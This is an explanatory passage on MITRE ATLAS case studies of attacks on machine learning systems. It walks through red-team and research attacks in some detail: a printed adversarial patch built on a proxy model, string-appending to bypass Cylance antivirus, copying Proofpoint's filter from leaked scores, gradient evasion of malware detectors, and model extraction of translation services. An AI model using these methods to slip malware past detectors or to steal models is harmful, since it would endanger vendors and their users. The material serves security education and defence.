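# The MITRE ATLAS case studies: what they record about attacks on deployed machine learning systems

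## What an ATLAS case study is and how it is made

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public knowledge base of attacks on artificial intelligence systems. Its publisher, MITRE, is an American non-profit that runs research centers for the US government. MITRE (2023) describes the contents as tactics and techniques drawn from "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. Red teams are authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses, so ATLAS covers attacks by testers as well as by criminals and spies.

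In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one step, and a technique is a method of achieving that aim. The website arranges them in a matrix, with techniques listed under the tactics they serve. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), release 2026.07 of the data file behind the site, has 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. These include reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from reading its internals to standing in front of its camera, and AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as crafting a deceptive input. One technique can serve several tactics. For example, fooling a model counts as defense evasion when malware gets past a detector, as initial access when a fraudster passes a face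 check, and as impact when the wrong answer is itself the goal.

ATLAS took its layout from ATT&CK but has different rules for what to include. According to MITRE's *Contribute*, ATT&CK excludes laboratory proofs of concept and anything that only red teams have done. ATLAS accepts both, so a reader has to check what kind of event each case study describes.

### The fields of a record

A case study is a numbered record of one attack or campaign. In release 2026.07, the numbers run from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067, but they do not follow the order of events. For example, CS0000 covers a test from 2020, while CS0009 covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016.

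Each record gives a name, a short description, a type, the actor who carried out the attack, and the target. The type is either "incident", for a case reported as a real-world event, or "exercise", for a test or demonstration by researchers or a red team. All incidents but one, and no exercises, also have a reporter field, which names whoever brought the case to light. The exception is a case at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, where an outside researcher got into a private code repository because a misconfiguration let anyone register an account. That researcher was not out to do harm, so a case labeled "incident" does not always involve a real adversary, meaning someone who attacked for gain, harm, espionage or mischief.

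Each date has a granularity of day, month or year. Microsoft's red-team exercise on one of its own Azure cloud services is dated 1 January 2020 with the granularity "year", which means only that it happened some time in 2020. All but five of the 68 records also link to outside references, such as a paper, a company's blog post or a court announcement. For those five, the reader has only MITRE's summary.

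The procedure follows these fields and is an ordered list of steps. Each step pairs a technique with a tactic, describes what the actor did, and links to the next step. Some procedures are short, such as the three-step one for a malicious package that reached users of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

### One record in full: the attack on a face identification service

In CS0012, MITRE's own AI red team attacked a commercial face identification service, which compares a face with a list of known people and returns a match. The procedure has ten steps.

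| Step | Tactic | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gathered information about the target model |
| 2 | Initial Access | Got into the service through a valid account |
| 3 | AI Model Access | Reached the interface (API) that returns the model's answers |
| 4 | Discovery | Queried the model to list the identities it could return |
| 5 | Resource Development | Acquired representative open-source data |
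| 6 | AI Attack Staging | Built a proxy model from that data |
| 7 | AI Attack Staging | Optimized a visual pattern against the proxy |
| 8 | Resource Development | Printed the pattern as a patch |
| 9 | AI Model Access | Placed the patch in the physical environment |
| 10 | Impact | Caused the service to misidentify as intended |

This is an evasion attack, which changes a model's input to cause an error without changing the model. The team wanted a targeted error, in which the service returns a particular wrong answer rather than just failing to recognize someone. This explains step 4, because an attacker who wants the service to identify someone as a certain person has to know which people it can identify.

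In steps 5 to 7, the team worked around its limited access to the service. It had black-box access, so it could only submit inputs and read outputs. Designing a deceptive pattern efficiently requires white-box access, a view of the model's internals that lets the attacker calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the output. So the team built a proxy model, a stand-in that imitates the target, which it could inspect fully and work on for as long as it liked. An attacker can train a proxy on similar data, as the team did, train it on outputs collected from the target, or use a ready-made model. Attacks of this kind rely on transfer: models that do the same job often share weaknesses, so a pattern that fools the proxy has a fair chance of fooling the target. Transfer is not guaranteed, and the team tested it only in step 10. Because the preparation happens offline, the victim has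 little opportunity to notice it, which MITRE says is true of AI Attack Staging in general.

A printed patch raises a difficulty that a digital image does not. The camera will see it tilted, at some distance, in whatever light there is, and a pattern tuned to one exact view may stop working in the next. The team's answer was a method called expectation over transformation. In its general form, let $x$ be the scene, $\delta$ the pattern on the patch, $y^*$ the identity that the attacker wants the model to return, and $t$ a transformation (a rotation, a change of scale, a change of brightness) drawn at random from a set $T$. The attacker looks for

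$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P_{\text{proxy}}(y^* \mid t(x,\delta))\big]$$

that is, for the pattern that makes the proxy most confident of the wrong identity on average over many simulated views. In practice a program draws a batch of random views, works out which small change to the pattern would help most across the batch, makes the change, and repeats.

CS0012 establishes, on MITRE's word, that a skilled team carried out the whole attack chain against a commercial product. The record does not name the vendor or give a success rate, a number of attempts or an outside reference. Its date, 1 January 2020 with the granularity "day", looks like a placeholder for the year. An older and shorter account in MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, from 2020, adds that the patch reached the service in an input stream sent through its API. This suggests that the team filmed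 the patch themselves and did not have to fool a camera on somebody else's premises. Neither account mentions a liveness check, which tests whether a live person, rather than a picture or video, is in front of the camera. Fraudsters who attack identity checks often have to get past one.

### Other kinds of attack

Evasion is the most common theme of the early records, but several other kinds of attack recur in the collection. Poisoning, for example, corrupts the data or the model so that the model later behaves differently. Tay is the standard example because it learned from conversations that hostile users supplied.

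Model extraction means copying a model or its abilities, either by taking its files or by learning from its answers. In 2020, MITRE used "extraction" only for copies that closely match the original, and "replication" for looser imitations, such as those an attacker might build for reconnaissance. A proxy model only needs to be a looser imitation.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker doesn't need to interact with the model directly. Supply-chain compromise reaches victims through software, data or models that they trust and install. The PyTorch package worked this way and didn't require any model to make an error.

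### Who submits cases, and on what terms

The collection began as an effort to persuade security staff that attacks on machine learning systems were a present risk. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released a forerunner of ATLAS, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 other organizations. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that 25 of 28 businesses surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and that security analysts generally thought of the risk as futuristic. In response, Microsoft and MITRE filled the matrix with attacker behavior they had vetted as effective against production systems, meaning systems in actual use.

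The first call for cases reflects that purpose. MITRE asked contributors to check three things before they wrote in:

- The attack exploits a weakness that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine learning system.
- The target is a production, commercial system, whether a cloud service or a model built into a device or program.
- The contributor has permission to share the information, or has published the research, and has practiced responsible disclosure (telling the affected company through the proper channels first).

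Contributors submitted a case study by emailing a summary, a mapping of the attack onto the matrix and any related resources. Some, such as the two researchers who got past Proofpoint's email filter, described their own attacks. Others reported attacks they had seen or heard of. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the project's front page, lists where several contributors worked. Christiaan Beek of McAfee reported a flood of altered ransomware samples on the file-scanning site VirusTotal, and Henry Xuef of the Chinese payments company Ant Group reported a fraud against a facial recognition system.

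The conditions seem to have served more as guidance than as strict requirements. In one of the original cases, researchers rebuilt GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using public documentation and similar data, without attacking a running service. MITRE noted of the Clearview AI case that "No Adversarial ML techniques were used". The editors also wanted a range of attacks, attackers (from average users to fully equipped red teams), ways of hosting a model, and uses. Choosing cases for variety is a sensible way to teach analysts what can happen, but a poor way to measure how often it happens. The condition about permission further skews the collection toward people who publish.

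In 2024 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center with corporate members, started the Secure AI project to strengthen ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies for taking part, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, and credit the project with helping to produce more than 20 new case studies. The project also introduced new submission workflows and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

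The other change is for incidents that victims would rather not publicize. In October 2024 MITRE announced a separate sharing scheme, in which anyone can submit an incident and a community of trusted contributors receives the data in protected, anonymized form. That community may therefore know about some real attacks that never become public case studies.

### Maturity levels

Since 2025 ATLAS has also graded the evidence behind its techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels with version 5.0.0 of the data:

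- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has been effective in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized**: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

The grade applies to each technique rather than to the whole case, so a single record can mix levels. In release 2026.07, for example, CS0012 includes two realized techniques (using valid accounts and evading a model) and two that are only demonstrated (building a proxy model and making physical countermeasures, such as a printed patch). The two demonstrated techniques are the ones that took real expertise, and MITRE does not credit any threat actor with using them.

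The grades are easy to misread because techniques differ in breadth. "Evade AI Model" includes optimized patches and deepfakes, but also the man who passed an identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photo on his forged driver's license. Under the definition, one crude success by a real criminal is enough to grade the whole technique as realized, and the grade does not distinguish a method that criminals used once from one they use every day.

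### How the collection has grown

The 2020 page had 11 cases. The total was 13 by the launch of the ATLAS website and 15 by October 2021, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) and *October 2021* (2021) release notes. Version 5.0.0 of the data, from September 2025, had 33 cases, 18 more than in October 2021.

The collection has since more than doubled. Based on the creation dates in release 2026.07, there were 42 cases by 7 November 2025, 57 by the end of March 2026 and 68 by 31 July 2026. These dates are less reliable for the early years. The PyTorch record, for example, is dated February 2022, ten months before the attack it describes. Most of the new records concern language models and the agents built on them, which are programs that can use tools and act on a user's behalf.

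This growth in the catalogue does not measure growth in attacks. MITRE can add a record years after the event. In September 2025, for example, it added a case from December 2022 in which attackers tried to get phishing sites past a commercial detector. Most of the growth has also come from tests and demonstrations, and fewer than a third of the 68 cases are labelled "incident".

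## Tests against malware detectors and email filters

In five of the early exercises, between 2019 and 2021, security researchers tested systems that separate malicious files, network traffic or email from harmless ones. A typical detector measures features of a suspicious file, such as its size or the text inside it, without running it. It combines these features into a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

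An attacker who alters malware has to keep the program working, whereas an altered photograph only has to look right to a person. Adding harmless material usually doesn't break a program, but deleting or rewriting parts of it may, so most of these attacks add material.

MITRE names a target in each record, but in three cases the testers attacked a replica (a model that resembles the product's model) or another stand-in instead of the product customers were running.

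| Case | Testers | Target named in ATLAS | What the testers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS0003 | Skylight Cyber | CylancePROTECT and Cylance Smart Antivirus | The model inside the product |
| CS0008 | Silent Break Security | Proofpoint's email protection system | The live filter, after practice on a copy |
| CS0014 | Kaspersky | Kaspersky's antimalware model | A network built to resemble the product's model |
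| CS0000 | Palo Alto Networks | Palo Alto Networks' malware detection system | A replica trained on similar data |
| CS0001 | Palo Alto Networks | Palo Alto Networks' detector of machine-generated domain names | A publicly available detector |

### Cylance: a bias inside the product

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced that it could make almost any malicious program look harmless to Cylance's antivirus. Cylance, then part of BlackBerry, had built its product around a neural network. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Skylight Cyber wrote that it chose this target because anyone could obtain the product and Cylance was a leading vendor. The researchers said they were not AI experts.

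The researchers got nearly everything they needed from the product itself. With detailed logging switched on, it recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852 after the researchers had changed one byte of it. The model was also stored on the user's computer, in encrypted form. The researchers wrote a small program that loaded the model and called Cylance's scoring code. This amounted to white-box access, because they could score any file and watch the calculation as it ran.

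The calculation began by turning each file into a list of 7,000 numbers. Three matrices then reduced the list to a single score:

$$s = \phi_3\big(C\,\phi_2(B\,\phi_1(A x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $A$ reduces it to 256 numbers, $B$ turns those into another 256, and $C$ produces the score $s$, between −1 and 1. The functions $\phi$ are non-linear, which lets the network represent more than a weighted sum.

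A separate mechanism could override this score if the file closely matched one of a few dozen known families of programs, good or bad. The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the approved programs, but a close match depended on thousands of features, some extremely hard to change. So they looked instead for a small set of features with a large effect on the main model. Many features depended only on which text strings the file contained, and strings are easy to add.

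The researchers still had to find out which strings the model favored, because the product stored only hashes, which are short codes computed from the strings. One entry in the list of exceptions named an online game. They guessed that Cylance had added the exception after its model misjudged the game, and that later retraining had taught the model to favor files with similar text. They bought the game, copied about 5 MB of strings from its main program, and appended them to the altered Mimikatz. The score rose from −852 to 999. They then cut the addition to 60 KB by checking the strings against the stored hashes.

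MITRE ATLAS attributes the bypass instead to the override mechanism overruling the main model. In Skylight Cyber's account, the exception list only helped identify which strings to use, and those strings changed the main model's own score. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can delete a faulty exception without changing the model but must change the model to remove a bias.

The method worked on all ten of the most common malware families of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security. On a larger set of 384 malicious files, it made 340 (88.54%) look harmless after the researchers added the strings several times. They also ran some of the modified programs on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product blocked them. None of the other four exercises includes a test like this.

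Skylight Cyber published its findings without giving the vendor a chance to prepare a fix. The company replied in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way past one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". It also disputed the success rate. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50% in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center considered the attacker's effort low at either rate, since even an unskilled attacker could add the strings without rewriting the malware.

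Cylance added controls to detect tampering with features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It updated its cloud systems first, then the software on customers' computers. In the notice, Cylance said an automatic patch had "fully remediated" the flaw, and the notice dates the patch to 21 July. But on 7 September Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Skylight Cyber could not check Cylance's assurance about the enterprise edition.

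The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these particular strings, but thought attackers could "almost certainly" still evade detection by tampering with the remaining features. It advised customers to add other layers of detection, for example at the email server or web proxy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) passed on the warning in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

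### Proofpoint: a copy built from leaked scores

Will Pearce and Nick Landers, then at Silent Break Security, had much less access to their target, Proofpoint's email filter. The filter runs on mail servers, and they did not have its model. But it wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed, the technical lines sent with each message. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) describe their code, Proof Pudding, as a tool for stealing scored datasets and building a "copy-cat model" from them.

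The researchers sent many emails through the system and collected the scores it put in the headers. They chose one score that tracked a message's overall safety, from 1 to 999, with higher meaning safer. They then trained a small neural network to imitate the system by predicting this score from the words in an email, ignoring their order. They used the network to find words that raised or lowered the score. Finally, they wrote malicious emails with favorable wording and sent them to the real system, which gave them high scores.

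Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that Skylight Cyber had rediscovered the "good word" attack, which researchers described for spam filters in 2005. Pearce and Landers used the same weakness, but learned the good words from a copy of the model instead of from the product's own files.

The researchers did attack the deployed filter, but there is little public evidence of how often they succeeded. MITRE's case record gives no count of emails and no delivery rate. The public vulnerability entry, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, covers versions up to 8 September 2019 and describes the delivery of malicious emails only as the attacker's goal. The abstract of their conference talk, DerbyCon's *42* (2019), is about red teams' general use of machine learning.

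Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) does not deny that the copying worked. It argues that the copied score mattered little, for several reasons:

- The score was an interim value in a spam engine, and the product did not use it directly to block spam.
- The engine did not detect viruses or other malware.
- Most customers also ran a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time for each recipient, so a copy trained on a batch of old scores would not describe it.
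- The company updated its spam rules every five minutes.

Proofpoint acknowledged that the flaw affected all versions of its Email Protection product, but rated its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Its advice shows that an attacker could see the headers if a customer's mail system accepted messages for people who did not exist and then sent them back with the scores attached. Proofpoint recommended rejecting such messages earlier, and told customers that they could also switch the score header off.

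Citing Proofpoint's own statement, Raff and colleagues also judged the risk low because the test had not targeted other parts of the system. That judgment is reasonable, but the researchers did not test whether those other parts would have caught the emails.

### Kaspersky: an attack on its own detector

In 2021 the antivirus company Kaspersky published the most detailed of the five tests. Its researchers described what they called a gray-box attack, which falls between white-box and black-box attacks. In a gray-box attack, the model runs on the company's servers, but software on the user's computer extracts the features and sends them to the model. An attacker can take this software apart to learn which features matter, and can scan any file to get a verdict, without seeing the model. Kaspersky described this arrangement as typical of the industry, because features are much smaller than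 files and sending them off the user's machine raises fewer legal problems.

The company built a neural network "similar to our product model" and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. The features came from each file's header, the layout of its sections, statistics on the bytes in those sections, and its text strings. The researchers set the threshold to allow only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files. At that setting, the network detected about 60% of the malware in the test collection.

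The attack used gradients, which show how a small change in each feature would shift the score. If $F(x)$ is the malware score for features $x$, each step of the attack has roughly this form:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \eta\,\nabla_x F(x_k)\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\Pi$ is a correction that returns the features to values a real file could have. For example, section sizes had to stay within a reasonable range, and counts of byte values had to add up. The researchers added new sections to a file without changing the existing ones, so that the malware would normally still run. They handled strings separately, because the network represented them as a row of bits that an attacker could switch on but not off. At each step they switched on the bit that would lower the score the most.

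When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, this let about 89% of the malicious files evade detection. Changing strings alone worked for 80%, and changing section statistics alone worked for about 73%. The researchers also looked for a single section that would disguise any file, as Skylight Cyber's strings nearly did against Cylance. An average of all the successful sections disguised only 17% of files, and a set of several averages reached 25–30%. They therefore found no easy method that worked on every file, although an attacker could still disguise most files individually.

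For the gray-box attack, the researchers trained proxy models with different numbers and sizes of layers, using files that had not been in the original training set. They labeled these files once with verdicts from the full antivirus product and once with verdicts from the original network alone. They ran the attack on the proxies and tested the results on the original network. The gray-box attack did about as well as the white-box attack, and sometimes better, but needed more steps. Keeping the model on a server gave it little protection because the attacker still knew the features.

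According to MITRE's summary, the Kaspersky team evaded "one of Kaspersky's antimalware ML models", and MITRE's procedure says they checked the altered files against the antivirus product. Kaspersky's article instead describes a check against the team's own network, built to resemble the product's. The researchers also simplified the attack on strings by switching on single bits, although a real string would usually switch on several. They reported that this made almost no difference, but it suggests that they ran part of the experiment on the network's list of features rather than on finished files.

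Kaspersky also tried several defenses. Training a second network on the first one's scores did not help, and neither did adding random noise during training. Another method scored each file repeatedly with random parts of the network disabled, because altered files tend to produce more variable scores. It caught 50% of the altered files but also flagged about 10% of the originals.

The researchers considered monotonic networks more promising against this attack. In these networks, adding material to a file can only raise the malware score, so an attacker gains nothing by adding harmless sections or strings. This property would in principle have defeated Skylight Cyber's method, but it would not stop an attacker who can remove or rewrite suspicious material.

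Kaspersky argued that an error by one model would not cause its products to miss malware, because they also use behavioral analysis, detection rules and human analysts. The 60% detection rate supports part of this argument, since the full product caught malware that the network missed. But the published results do not include how many of the altered files the full product would have caught.

### Palo Alto Networks: two stand-ins

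The security company Palo Alto Networks contributed two tests, which ATLAS dates only to 2020. Neither record mentions a resulting change to a product.

In CS0000, the team built and then evaded a detector for command-and-control traffic, the messages that malware exchanges with its operators. They based the model on a published design for detecting malicious web addresses and trained it on the headers of about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious web messages. It caught about 99% of malicious messages, with a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. To evade it, they removed fields from malicious headers that this kind of traffic does not usually need, then queried the model and adjusted the headers until it classified them as harmless with more than 80% confidence.

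MITRE lists the company's malware detection system as the target, but according to the team's own summary, they attacked a model they had built, which had similar training data and performance to the production model. The summary describes no other model, although the last step of the procedure mentions "online evasion" of a detector, which could suggest an attack on the product. The procedure includes no test of the finished headers on the production model, though the company presumably had access to it. The 80% is the model's confidence in its wrong answers, not a success rate, and the record omits how many headers the team tried.

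CS0001 is about domain generation algorithms, which malware uses to produce long lists of domain names. The malware's operators register some of these names, so defenders cannot cut off contact by blocking one address. The names often look odd, and a neural network can learn to spot them from their characters. The team tested a publicly available network that does this on about 50 million names from 64 families of malware. The network detected more than 70% of the names in only 16 of the families. After the team inserted one string into each name, the detection rate for all 16 families fell below 25%.

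This is a large drop from a small change, but the network was already performing poorly on three quarters of the families. It also was not Palo Alto Networks' product, although MITRE names the company's detection module as the target. MITRE also claims that the technique evades most machine learning detectors of such names, but the procedure in its record includes results for only one. The team more modestly suggested that security companies use the technique to test their detectors before deployment.

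### Whether results on a replica carry over

A replica can agree with a product on nearly all ordinary files and still be a poor guide to evading it. Researchers usually measure agreement as

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

where $f$ is the product's verdict, $\hat f$ is the replica's, and the $x_i$ are files from a test set. An attacker needs something else: an altered file $x'$ that both of them judge harmless. Such a file is designed to be unusual, and the test set says little about how the two compare on unusual files. The product also has other layers and receives updates, and the replica does not.

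In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET and McAfee. Their replicas agreed with the products on 97.43% of files. Yet when they used the replicas to guide two existing evasion methods, only 9.43% of the altered files got past the products with one method and 20.87% with the other. If products in 2020 were similar, the Palo Alto Networks replica could have performed just like the production model and still have been little help to the team in evading it.

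In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues trained their replicas to predict which small regions of a file each product relied on, and changed those regions. On average, 83.78% of the altered files evaded detection, and the rate was at least 75% for every product. In a check of 48 altered programs, about 92% still worked. The two older methods had apparently failed because they changed the wrong parts of the files.

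The tests covered only static scanning, so they do not show whether the products would have stopped the malware once it ran. They also did not test machine learning alone. Detection of most of the malware depended on fewer than 20 critical bytes, which is more typical of traditional signatures (fixed patterns that identify known malware) than of a neural network that weighs thousands of features.

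Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, found that altered malware evaded an academic benchmark model far more often than it evaded most leading antivirus products. They altered malware with several automatic tools and tested it against EMBER, an open model from 2018 that academics often use as a benchmark. Depending on the dataset, 98.35% or 92.20% of the files that EMBER had originally detected got past it after being altered. Most of the ten leading antivirus products tested through VirusTotal resisted well, although some less prominent ones were highly vulnerable. Tools that had trained against EMBER did especially badly against the leading products.

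These figures should be read with caution. The products on VirusTotal may run with different settings from those customers use, and Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still worked. EMBER is also an old and rather weak detector, since it recognized only 42.1% of the malware in one of the two datasets before the files were altered. EMBER2024, a successor from 2025, recognized 97.6% and was harder to evade.

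Other recent work suggests that attacks can take less effort. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to alter Android malware so that it evaded detectors, using only the detectors' verdicts. It succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors, and what it learned from one detector carried over to others. Retraining detectors on the altered files made them more robust than earlier methods did. In *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps used a language model to work out the detections, rules and models inside a commercial security product, a task that Skylight Cyber had done by hand.

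### Whether criminals use these methods

The five exercises showed weaknesses in two deployed products and in three models that resembled deployed ones or did a similar job, but they do not show that criminals exploited those weaknesses. Raff and colleagues reviewed supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from ATLAS, and considered whether, in each case, a real attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal.

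They argue that malware writers usually have an easier way to evade detection. Criminals can buy or download packers, which scramble a program's contents so that a scanner cannot read them, then unscramble them when the program runs. Someone with a working packer has little reason to train a proxy model and compute gradients.

The Cylance case is the clearest exception. Skylight Cyber considered using its strings simpler than using a packer, because packing adds an unpacking stage, which brings complications and can cause compatibility problems. Raff and colleagues generally consider white-box attacks impractical, but they accept that this one was realistic because antivirus companies put their models on home users' computers, where anyone can study them. They consider a model built to withstand such manipulation one of the few workable defenses. They still class the case as one that researchers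 had disclosed and that "might not have been confirmed in the wild".

EMBER2024 includes 6,315 real malware files, collected between September 2023 and December 2024, that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. Their evasion alone does not show whether their makers had studied a machine learning model, used a packer or written something new. Later ATLAS incidents, such as phishing pages with altered logos and malware carrying a prompt injection, are better evidence that attackers sometimes target the model itself. Successful attacks are also hard to count, because a fooled detector records the file as harmless.

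## Tests against cloud services, mobile apps, shared models and training data

Companies build malware detectors and email filters to withstand attackers. Another group of ATLAS exercises covers systems that mostly serve other purposes, such as translation websites and phone apps, as well as the public model repositories and image lists that developers build on.

In some of these exercises, the researchers attacked a live system. In others, they counted how many systems were open to attack, or tried the attack only on their own copy. ATLAS labels all of them "exercise", and its procedures often mix steps the researchers took with steps an attacker could take next.

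| Case | What the researchers did to real systems or users | What they only simulated or left undone |
|---|---|---|
| CS0010, Azure service | Stole the model and fooled the production service | – |
| CS0005, translation services | Copied three services and caused errors on the live sites | – |
| CS0007, GPT-2 | Nothing | Rebuilt the model from public information |
| CS0013, mobile apps | Nothing on users' phones | Planted backdoors in their own copies of 54 apps |
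| CS0058, Google Photos | Extracted models from the released app | – |
| CS0019, PoisonGPT | Published an altered model | Harm to anyone who used it |
| CS0027, fake organizations | Drew employees into fake company accounts | Theft of credentials and further tampering |
| CS0028, container registries | Downloaded files from open registries | Replacing the models inside them |
| CS0025, image datasets | Bought expired domains and counted downloads | Poisoning, on a local copy of one dataset |

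### An Azure service: stealing the model first

In CS0010, Microsoft's AI red team set out to disrupt an internal Azure service. MITRE ATLAS lists eight steps:

1. The team gathered information about the target model.
2. They entered the network through a valid account.
3. They found the model file and the training data they needed.
4. They copied the model and data out by conventional means.
5. They used the stolen model and data to craft deceptive inputs offline.
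6. They reached the live model through an exposed API.
7. They submitted the inputs to check that they worked on the production system.
8. They replayed the inputs and achieved their goals.

Steps 2 to 4 were ordinary intrusion and made the rest much easier. Unlike MITRE's team in the face identification test, Microsoft's team did not need a proxy model, because it had stolen the target model itself. An input that fooled the stolen copy would also fool the live model, unless the service ran a different version or processed inputs before the model saw them. In step 7, the team checked for such differences.

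Ordinary access control was therefore the most important defense here. Without the model file, the team would have needed a proxy model or many queries. But the case gives little idea of how hard the attack was, because MITRE does not identify the service, explain how the team got the account, or report the number of inputs or the success rate.

In CS0011, another Microsoft team used a public base model and an automated program to find changes to images that made a new Microsoft product misclassify them. The changes were too small for people to notice.

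### Translation services: copying a model through its answers

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran using only black-box access. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences, collected the German translations, and trained a separate model on the pairs for each service.

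The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. Each copy came within 0.6 points of the original on a standard set of news sentences and within 0.9 points on transcripts of talks. The researchers also copied Google's Nepali-to-English system, using about 2.1 million Nepali sentences. That copy scored 22.0 against Google's 22.1, while the best public system scored 15.1.

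The researchers estimated what it would cost to collect the English–German data. Google's official API would have charged $12,803 for about 641 million characters, and a Bing subscription covering the same text cost $6,000. Collecting translations from a service's free web page, at five seconds per sentence, would take 6,207 machine hours, or about $10 on the cheapest rented computers. That is more than eight months on one machine, so an attacker who wanted the data quickly would have to use many at once. The estimates leave out the cost of training the copy, and the $10 figure assumes that the website does not limit queries.

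According to MITRE ATLAS, the team used published papers to identify the datasets and model designs behind the services. Wallace and colleagues instead treated both as unknown, and checked that the services had not trained on the submitted sentences. They had also run simulations in which the copy used different data and a different kind of network from its target. These differences lowered the BLEU score by less than one point, from 34.6 to 33.8. The attack therefore requires less knowledge of the target than the ATLAS procedure suggests.

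The copies then served as proxy models, which the researchers used to calculate which change to a sentence would do the most damage. A translation model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers $e_i$. To choose a replacement at position $i$, the researchers looked for

$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}} \; e'^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the model's vocabulary and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the translation goes wrong in the desired way. The formula only approximates the effect of a replacement, so they tested the 50 most promising candidates at each position and kept the best. They repeated this until the attack worked.

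In one type of attack, the researchers tried to change a particular word in the translation to its opposite. In another, they turned a malicious sentence into apparent nonsense that still produced the malicious translation. They tested both on 200 sentences.

| Result | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes that worked on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Share of these that also worked on the live service | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
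| Nonsense attacks that worked on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Share of these that also worked on the live service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

Multiplying the rates gives the chance that the attack changes a word on the live service, which is about 19% per sentence for Google, 10% for Bing and 18% for Systran. Those rates are high enough for someone who wants embarrassing examples and can try many sentences, but too low for someone who needs to corrupt one particular message. In one successful example, changing 100°F to 102°F in a cry for help made Google give the temperature as 22°C.

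The researchers also found phrases that caused errors when added to almost any sentence. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times made Systran's output almost unrelated to its original translation. Another phrase made Bing drop both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 tests. This could help someone hide part of a message from a reader who relies on the translation.

Attacks prepared on a copy of Google's translation service worked on the real one about twice as often as attacks prepared on a model trained on public translations, which worked 8.8% of the time. Even so, most attacks that fooled a copy failed on the live service.

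Wallace and colleagues reported their findings to all three companies and proposed a defense in which the service generates 100 alternative translations and picks a good one that would mislead a copy in training. In a simulation, this lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's own from 34.6 to 33.8. The defense would therefore slow copying but not stop it, while reducing translation quality and using more computing power. Model copying has become a bigger problem since then, and ATLAS now also includes mass querying of Anthropic's Claude models by rival companies.

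### GPT-2: a copy without an attack

In CS0007, two researchers at Brown University also reproduced a model, but without querying or entering anyone's system. In 2019 OpenAI had released a small version of GPT-2 with a technical description, but held back the full version because it was concerned that people would use it for spam, impersonation or fake news. The researchers took the code of Grover, a similar public model, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. They rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and trained the model on computers that Google lent to academics. According to MITRE ATLAS, their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets.

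ATLAS names GPT-2 as the target, but the Brown researchers got around OpenAI's decision to withhold the model rather than any technical protection. Limiting queries or looking for suspicious accounts can stop the kind of copying that worked on the translation services, but neither would have affected the Brown researchers, who used only what OpenAI had published. The case is evidence of how long a company can keep a capability to itself once it has described the method.

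### Mobile apps: adding a backdoor to a finished model

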